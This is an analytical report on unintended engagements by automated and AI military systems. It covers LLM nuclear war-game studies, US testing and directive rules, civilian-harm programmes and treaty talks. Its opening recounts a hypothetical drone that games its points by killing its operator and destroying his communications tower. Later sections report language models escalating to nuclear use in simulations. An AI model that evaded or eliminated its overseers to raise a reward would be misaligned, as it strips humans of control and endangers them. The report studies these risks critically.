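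The best-known military example is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's report, he said that a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. When the operator did so, the drone killed him because he was preventing it from earning points. After engineers trained it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried his orders.

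Many newspapers reported this as a real simulation, but the Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, although he still thought the outcome plausible.

A simple example shows what would make this plausible. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. If the drone obeys, it scores 60. If it first stops the operator from communicating with it, it can score 100, but only if its rules let it attack when it receives no orders. If every strike needs explicit approval, cutting off the operator leaves it with zero. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator would remove the incentive to do so, but the drone could still score 100 by destroying the communications tower. Designers who penalise such shortcuts one by one have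 to anticipate all of them.

The drone would also need a simulator in which it could destroy the operator and the tower, and enough attempts to learn that doing so raised its score. A munition that only compares camera images with a fixed target profile does not try to earn points in flight. Kish and colleagues found a less dramatic form of the danger, the "go for broke" tactic, in their calculations for search munitions.

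### Automated forces that react to each other

Rules that look defensive can start a fight when two sides automate them. In a hypothetical case, two states' drones patrol a disputed strait. One state's drones follow foreign drones to photograph them, and the other's jam the radio of any aircraft that follows them closely. The first state's software treats a lost radio link near foreign forces as an attack, so a coastal battery fires at the foreign drone. The other state's battery automatically fires back at the launcher. If each battery takes three seconds to react, the second fires about six seconds after the jamming begins, while the duty officers are still reading the first alert.

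UNIDIR calls such interactions a "flash war" and lists them among the possible causes of failure. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to push US share prices down by about 9 per cent before they recovered most of the loss within minutes. A stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone, but two hostile forces have no shared authority that could stop both. They also keep their rules secret, so neither can test its software against the other's real settings. UNIDIR warns that operators may be unable to see such a feedback loop directly and may have to infer it.

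The financial crash did involve fast interaction between programs, but it is only an analogy for war. A missile battery can usually take fewer kinds of action than a trading program, and commanders can require approval for each shot.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have also looked for escalation in games between language models. These games are about decisions that governments make over days, rather than exchanges of fire within seconds.

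Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, let eight simulated nations interact for 14 turns, each representing a day. The same model controlled all eight nations in a game. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and could send any number of messages. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident at all. The last produced these shares of violent actions:

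| Model | Violent but not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4 Base | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-4 Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the scenario without an incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen. However, most differences between the first and last turns were not statistically significant, and the researchers called the study a proof of concept. It is now mainly of historical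 interest because developers have replaced all five models.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran 21 games between the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power. Every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

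At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne warns that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

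Three sides reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step and a built-in accident rule raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026), an online reply to the study, made this its main criticism. It says that the rule could only make actions more severe, that it took effect 46 times, and that its results were mixed in with the models' own choices.

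The criticism is right about all-out war. It explains less of the other results, because the 46 accidents are about 7 per cent of the roughly 650 actions in the tournament. The rule also can't explain why the models never chose a concession. The reply's other point, that the game tended to reward aggression, may explain more of the lack of concessions.

Some games openly reward a nuclear launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tells the model that its leaders expect it to "WIN" and that a nuclear launch eliminates the rival and wins at once. A model that recommends a launch in this game has followed its instructions, much like the program that circled in the lagoon.

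#### A larger test with less nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. The models chose either to threaten nuclear use or to carry it out in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

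Payne's figure is higher partly because it is a share of games rather than of individual decisions. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use in each independent decision would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's 95 per cent, even allowing for two players. The rest of the difference may come from the different models, opponents that fight back and the pressure to win.

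The models often answered inconsistently. All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences between countries may reflect real doctrine. They had no human answers for comparison.

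#### From the game to a fielded system

These experiments are weak evidence of how often a system in service would cause an attack. The designers chose the options, the goals and the penalties, and no human staff questioned the advice. A model that summarises reports inside Maven has a different task from one that plays a head of state. Jensen and colleagues say that any system in use needs its own tests, because its instructions, documents and tools may change its behaviour.

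Payne agrees in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He argues that their behaviour still matters because they are beginning to support human strategists and may soon inform lesser combat decisions. The models' inconsistency is probably the most relevant finding for these uses, because an officer who asks a question once can't tell whether asking it again a minute later would produce the opposite advice.

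### Testing for a military purpose

People justifying an attack afterwards can make almost any attack seem to have a military purpose. They can say that a missile that hit a wooden decoy launcher wore down the enemy, which has to build another, or that an accidental exchange of fire showed resolve. To test such claims, an investigator needs to know what advantage the commander expected when ordering the attack, and whether anyone recorded it at the time.

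| Purpose | A claim that fits almost any attack | A claim that an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | It cost the enemy something | It would destroy one of the brigade's three bridging vehicles before Thursday's river crossing |
| Deterrence | It showed resolve | It would make the enemy stop flying drones over the port within a week |
| Pressure | It made the enemy think again | It would cut fuel to a named unit and force it to withdraw |

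Some Israeli sources said the aim of bombing "power targets" in Gaza was to put pressure on civilians. Such pressure is not a military advantage under the law, so this aim fails the test even if planners recorded it in advance.

Attrition serves a military purpose if the losses reduce what the enemy can do. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the aim was to kill 50,000 Russians a month. The ministry had already raised the points awarded for killing or seriously wounding soldiers, and it counted more than 35,300 such casualties in March. Because Ukraine stated its aim beforehand, observers can compare these losses with Russian recruitment. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia was still offsetting its casualties with new contract soldiers. An individual strike could still help the unit that carried it out, for instance by stopping an assault.

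The record contains only what the commander expected, so investigators also have to establish the facts. A strike on a wooden decoy launcher may be very well documented and still serve no military purpose. A strike on a disabled tank may serve one if the enemy was about to tow the tank away for repair, but not if the attacking crew only wanted the points. An attack can have a military purpose even if it misses, such as a drone strike with a 30 per cent chance of stopping a supply lorry.

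The test is harder to apply to a chain of automatic reactions. In the strait, the second battery's shot has a purpose on its own because it might prevent another missile. The exchange as a whole serves no purpose, since neither government wanted it or expected to gain from it, but investigators would miss this if they examined only single shots.

Soldiers under fire can't write a justification before every shot, though a radio log may preserve the reason. For planned strikes, the more common problem is a stock justification. If 1,000 target files all state that the attack will "degrade enemy capability", a reader can't tell what anyone expected each strike to achieve. A language model could write a different, convincing reason for each file, but that would be worse if no officer had thought of those reasons before approving the strikes.

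## Measures against such strikes

The attack on the lorry full of irrigation pipes could result from a wrong record, a wrong label or a hurried approval, and a measure that prevents one of these may not prevent the others. For example, testing can reveal that software confuses pipes with launch tubes, but not that a database lists the lorry under its previous owner.

### How many tests are enough

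Suppose a force will accept a detector only if it mistakes fewer than 1 civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. Engineers test it on one lorry after another, it makes no mistakes, and they need to decide when to stop testing.

If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the detector would get a single lorry right with probability 0.999, and *n* independent lorries with probability 0.999 to the power of *n*. After 1,000 lorries that is still 37 per cent, so an inadequate detector could easily pass. For 95 per cent confidence, the test has to be long enough that such a detector would pass it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

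0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The engineers therefore need 2,995 lorries without an error, or about 3,000. If the detector makes one mistake along the way, they need about 4,700 in total. A useful shortcut is that after *n* error-free trials, the highest error rate they can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by *n*:

| Independent trials without an error | Highest error rate not ruled out |
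|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The trials have to be independent. A test on 100 film frames of each of 30 lorries produces 3,000 results, but a detector that gets a lorry right in one frame will usually get it right in the next. The test may therefore provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials.

The result applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place, so it is weaker evidence in a new theatre. If a force moves the detector from a desert to a snowy front, it can rely only on the trials in snow. If 150 of the 3,000 lorries stood in snow, the engineers know only that the error rate there is probably below 2 per cent, which is 20 times the limit they set.

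A software update can also make earlier test results unreliable. Retraining changes the detector's weights, and the new version can fail on images that the old one labelled correctly. Engineers can rerun the old test, but if they used its images to make the update, a perfect score is weak evidence that the detector will work on new images. A detector updated monthly would need 36,000 fresh trials a year, which may be affordable with recorded film but not with live missiles.

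Even if a test shows an error rate of only 1 in 1,000, the detector will still produce about ten false alerts in an area with 9,900 civilian objects. This estimate holds only if the mix of objects in the field matches the mix in the test, but an enemy will look for a pattern that fools the detector.

### The duties in Directive 3000.09

The main US rules on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons address some of these weaknesses. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, and tests for unanticipated behaviour. After a weapon's first operational tests, the department also requires tests of any further changes, to make sure they have not damaged critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

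The directive's design requirements address errors that testing can't remove. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request operator input. This limit reduces the risk even if the detector doesn't improve, because a search munition scans fewer civilian lorries in a smaller area. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and switch functions off. The directive also requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

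Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the force fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that:

- the design and the plan for using the weapon take account of risks to non-targets;
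- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force;
- tests under realistic conditions have assessed the weapon's reliability;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in a way nobody intended;
- someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Someone has to judge which differences are substantial. A detector that receives 12 small updates may end up very different from the original even though no single update seemed large enough to report.

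#### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, though the design and testing duties still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
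- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three may be used only against materiel, meaning equipment. An aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with people aboard, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt. Some of the best-documented mistakes with automated weapons therefore come from a category that the senior officials need not examine. The exemption has a practical basis, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile and these systems have a long record of use, although that record includes attacks on friendly aircraft.

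The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the force intends to use them. As Just Security pointed out about the Altius drone, a weapon that can act alone may count as semi-autonomous because an operator makes the final decision. The directive partly closes this gap by forbidding commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that requires approval without obtaining that approval. A commander under pressure might still break the rule, but the rule makes it harder to use a weapon this way by accident.

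The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause doesn't lift the separate duty to test, and it sets no time limit on waivers. Outsiders can't tell how often the review is waived. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through the process.

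The directive does not prevent strikes based on outdated target records, because a Tomahawk that hits its assigned coordinates is working as designed. The directive also does not cover software that only proposes targets.

#### What developers do in practice

For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office asked officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how they applied the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, a separate set of guidelines from 2021. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had found risks in using the product in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the product after deployment.

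Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a force would need monitoring to find out that a test result no longer applies. The division that helps developers follow the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a Pentagon release on faster approvals for counter-drone weapons. Officials are to treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions, and generally finish legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. An official who refuses a request must give written reasons to a central task force.

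Reusing data is sensible if the conditions are the same, and the release requires a new safety review when a material change creates a new risk. The rule on refusals may have more effect, because officials with doubts have a reason to approve if refusing requires a written defence and a long delay brings in the defence secretary's office. Pentagon leaders have openly favoured speed. In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly with military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

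### The rewriting of US policy in 2026

Two documents from 2026 could change these rules. One is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI. For safety, it requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and the memorandum also calls for plans for a test range. It does not mention unintended engagements. Its statement of purpose lists reduced harm to civilians as a possible benefit of AI, but the policy section, which the updated directive has to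 follow, does not mention harm to civilians.

A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. He emphasised the danger to US troops and allies, who, like civilians, can be victims of unintended engagements.

No new directive seems to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the date or issued a text without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine. The January 2023 edition therefore remains the latest public statement of how the United States defines unintended engagements and what it does to avoid them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets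 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. If the directive is still unsettled by then, the command will be buying weapons under rules that may change.

#### The unpublished targeting doctrine

The other document is the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. NDTV reports that it has a new chapter on AI and the future of targeting. According to that chapter, the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". AI is also supposed to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

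The doctrine also warns staff against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The Joint Staff named a stronger emphasis on reducing civilian harm as one of the main changes.

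The doctrine expects AI to compare data from several platforms and close gaps in intelligence. If this worked, it could prevent errors caused by outdated records or wrong labels, as long as the data came from separate observations. But the doctrine leaves full vetting of targets optional, and a general warning about overreliance is easy to ignore when officers are busy. An officer with 1,000 targets to review needs to know which check she must complete before approving each one.

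#### Proposals in Congress

Congress may impose more specific duties. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. It would also require autonomous systems to let operators stop them and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

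The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording such events is a habit of high-reliability organisations, which researchers have studied on aircraft carriers. If a detector wrongly flags a farm lorry as a target in one theatre and an analyst notices in time, staff elsewhere could learn of the problem before anyone dies. However, the repository would miss errors that nobody notices, and it would work only if most operators believed that reporting would not harm their careers.

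The Senate bill makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. A parallel House bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law.

### Staff who look for civilians

Rules for weapons do not cover the people who choose targets. The main US programme to change how those people work grew out of a misidentification. On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Kabul, analysts followed a white car for hours because they believed its driver was preparing an Islamic State attack. He worked for an aid group and was carrying water containers. A US drone strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

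A year later the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It provided for a central office on civilian protection, specialists in the regional commands, common records of reported harm, and better investigations. Staff were to study how civilians live in an area before an operation began there. To reduce misidentification, the plan also called for people whose job is to question what their colleagues believe about a target. In Kabul, such a person might have asked whether the man was loading something other than explosives into the car.

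These specialists can catch wrong data and wrong conclusions, whether a person or a program produced them. They can also point out that a real military target stands next to a school. But a commander can overrule them, and they are little help when an air-defence crew has three minutes to decide and no help once a munition is searching for targets on its own.

The measures resembled those that preceded the fall in civilian casualties in Afghanistan, so there was some reason to expect them to work. There was little time to test them before the Pentagon, under Hegseth, began to dismantle the programme in 2025, although Congress had required the central office by law. By the time of the war with Iran, Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

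Such a cut reduces the number of planned targets that specialists can check. If a specialist needs half an hour for each site and works eight hours a day, ten people can check 4,800 sites in 30 days. One person can check 480, which is less than half of the first day's targets in Iran. That person would also have to guess which sites to check, and nobody had listed the school in Minab as a doubtful case.

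#### Changes after Minab

Centcom tightened its checks after the strike on the school. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which retells Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System by Centcom, Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information about civilian life near a target and must do more to refresh planned targets before a commander approves a strike.

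These changes directly address the error in Minab, but Maven can't correct the official intelligence databases. If it flags a clinic that an old record lists as a barracks, an analyst can remove the clinic from the target list. Unless someone also corrects the record, the clinic can return on the next list, and an analyst with less time may miss the error.

The changes still require staff, because someone has to look into each alert and be able to stop the strike. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that wrong intelligence will cause deadly errors.

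### Using AI to protect civilians

Most military AI is used to find the enemy. The analyst Larry Lewis and his colleagues at CNA, which produced the studies of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, proposed using the same technology to look for civilians. They started from common ways strikes go wrong and asked where software could give a warning.

**People who enter the target area.** Staff often estimate civilian harm well before a strike, and someone may walk into view afterwards while the crew is watching the target. Software could watch the rest of the picture and alert the crew. Suppose a family arrives at a random moment in the last five minutes before impact. The crew can divert the missile until ten seconds before impact, and needs five more seconds to react to an alert. If the software detects nine in ten such families, it warns the crew in time in about 86 per cent of cases.

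Such an alert could have mattered in the Kabul strike. The US Air Force's inspector general found that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though a viewer would have had to look for the child to notice. But a camera can't film through a roof, so the alert would have missed pupils in their classrooms in Minab, and a warning is useless if the crew can't divert the weapon.

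**Protected sites.** Software can check roofs for a red cross or red crescent and compare target coordinates with lists of hospitals and schools. These checks can catch sites that planners overlooked. They miss clinics that are neither marked nor listed, and a marked building may hold weapons, so a person has to make the final judgement.

Software could help drone crews avoid confusing similar objects. If a drone loses a white car behind a building and picks up another white car on the far side, the software could compare the two images and warn that the match is doubtful. It would not help if the crew followed the right car but was wrong about the driver, as happened in Kabul.

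False alarms from these tools mostly waste time. The tools can still do harm if crews take the absence of an alert to mean that no civilians are present, because they may then be less careful than they would be without the software.

There is little public evidence from the field. The new functions in Maven are the closest thing to a wartime trial, and the only reported result is that they have caught some anomalies.

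### Testing the claim that automation saves lives

Supporters of military AI also claim that automation as a whole can reduce civilian deaths. This is plausible for individual strikes. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, so better identification could save many people. An uncrewed weapon can also wait before firing because it has no crew to protect, whereas the soldiers in Kunar fired at girls cutting grass partly because they feared an attack.

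Automation can also make it easier to carry out more strikes. If a tool cuts civilian deaths per strike by 30 per cent, total civilian deaths still rise once the force carries out over 43 per cent more strikes. With twice as many strikes, 40 per cent more civilians die. According to the revised US doctrine, AI is expected to raise the tempo of operations, so the number of strikes matters too. In Somalia, the campaign grew and deaths per strike rose slightly after Maven arrived, but the figures don't show how much of either change was due to the software and how much to the looser rules.

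Forces usually introduce new software in one unit after another, so they could test it fairly by drawing lots for the order. Researchers could then compare units that have the tool with units still waiting for it. Nobody would lose protection because of the test, since some units would have to wait anyway.

The smaller the tool's effect, the more strikes researchers would need to study. Suppose one strike in five harms civilians without the tool. If the tool halves that share, researchers would need about 200 strikes in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If the tool reduces the share only to 15 per cent, they would need about 900 in each group. The United States hit 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, so a large campaign would supply enough cases.

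Counting the victims is harder. Investigators should not know which strikes used the tool, and they need witnesses and site visits as well as aerial video, because the same cameras may have missed the civilians before the strike. They should report deaths per strike, total deaths, and the number of real targets hit and missed. Commanders would want to know if a tool protects civilians only by preventing most attacks, though such a tool might still be worth having.

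The test would measure a particular tool under particular rules. In the same campaign, a protective alert might save lives while a nomination program leads to deaths, and an average over "AI" would hide both effects.

### International limits

National rules bind only the state that makes them, and that state can rewrite them in 90 days. International proposals are meant to create more durable rules.

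The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life cycle, to train staff against automation bias and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Declaration covers all military AI, including decision-support software, which the US weapons directive leaves out. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. It is the weakest of these measures, because it is not legally binding and nobody inspects whether states keep their promises.

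The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of attacks. They would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require that a person be able to intervene.

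The ban on targeting people would rule out the weapon with "person" in its target profile. No practical limit on the search area would make that weapon safe near a town. The ban would also rule out using it against uniformed soldiers in an empty desert, where the risk to civilians is small. None of these rules would have saved the pupils in Minab, because people approved that strike in advance. For the same reason, such a treaty would not cover most of the reported errors in Gaza.

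#### The review conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

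About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel as the major military powers that opposed this approach. In earlier talks, all three argued that the law of war already regulates these weapons. China told the same forum in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

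The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. InfoCom (2026), a Greek news site, reports that Russian objections to the procedure caused some formal sessions to be cancelled. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

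Support looks broader outside the convention. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules quickly, perhaps because "an instrument" can also mean a non-binding text.

Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single government could block an agreement. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through such talks. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty.
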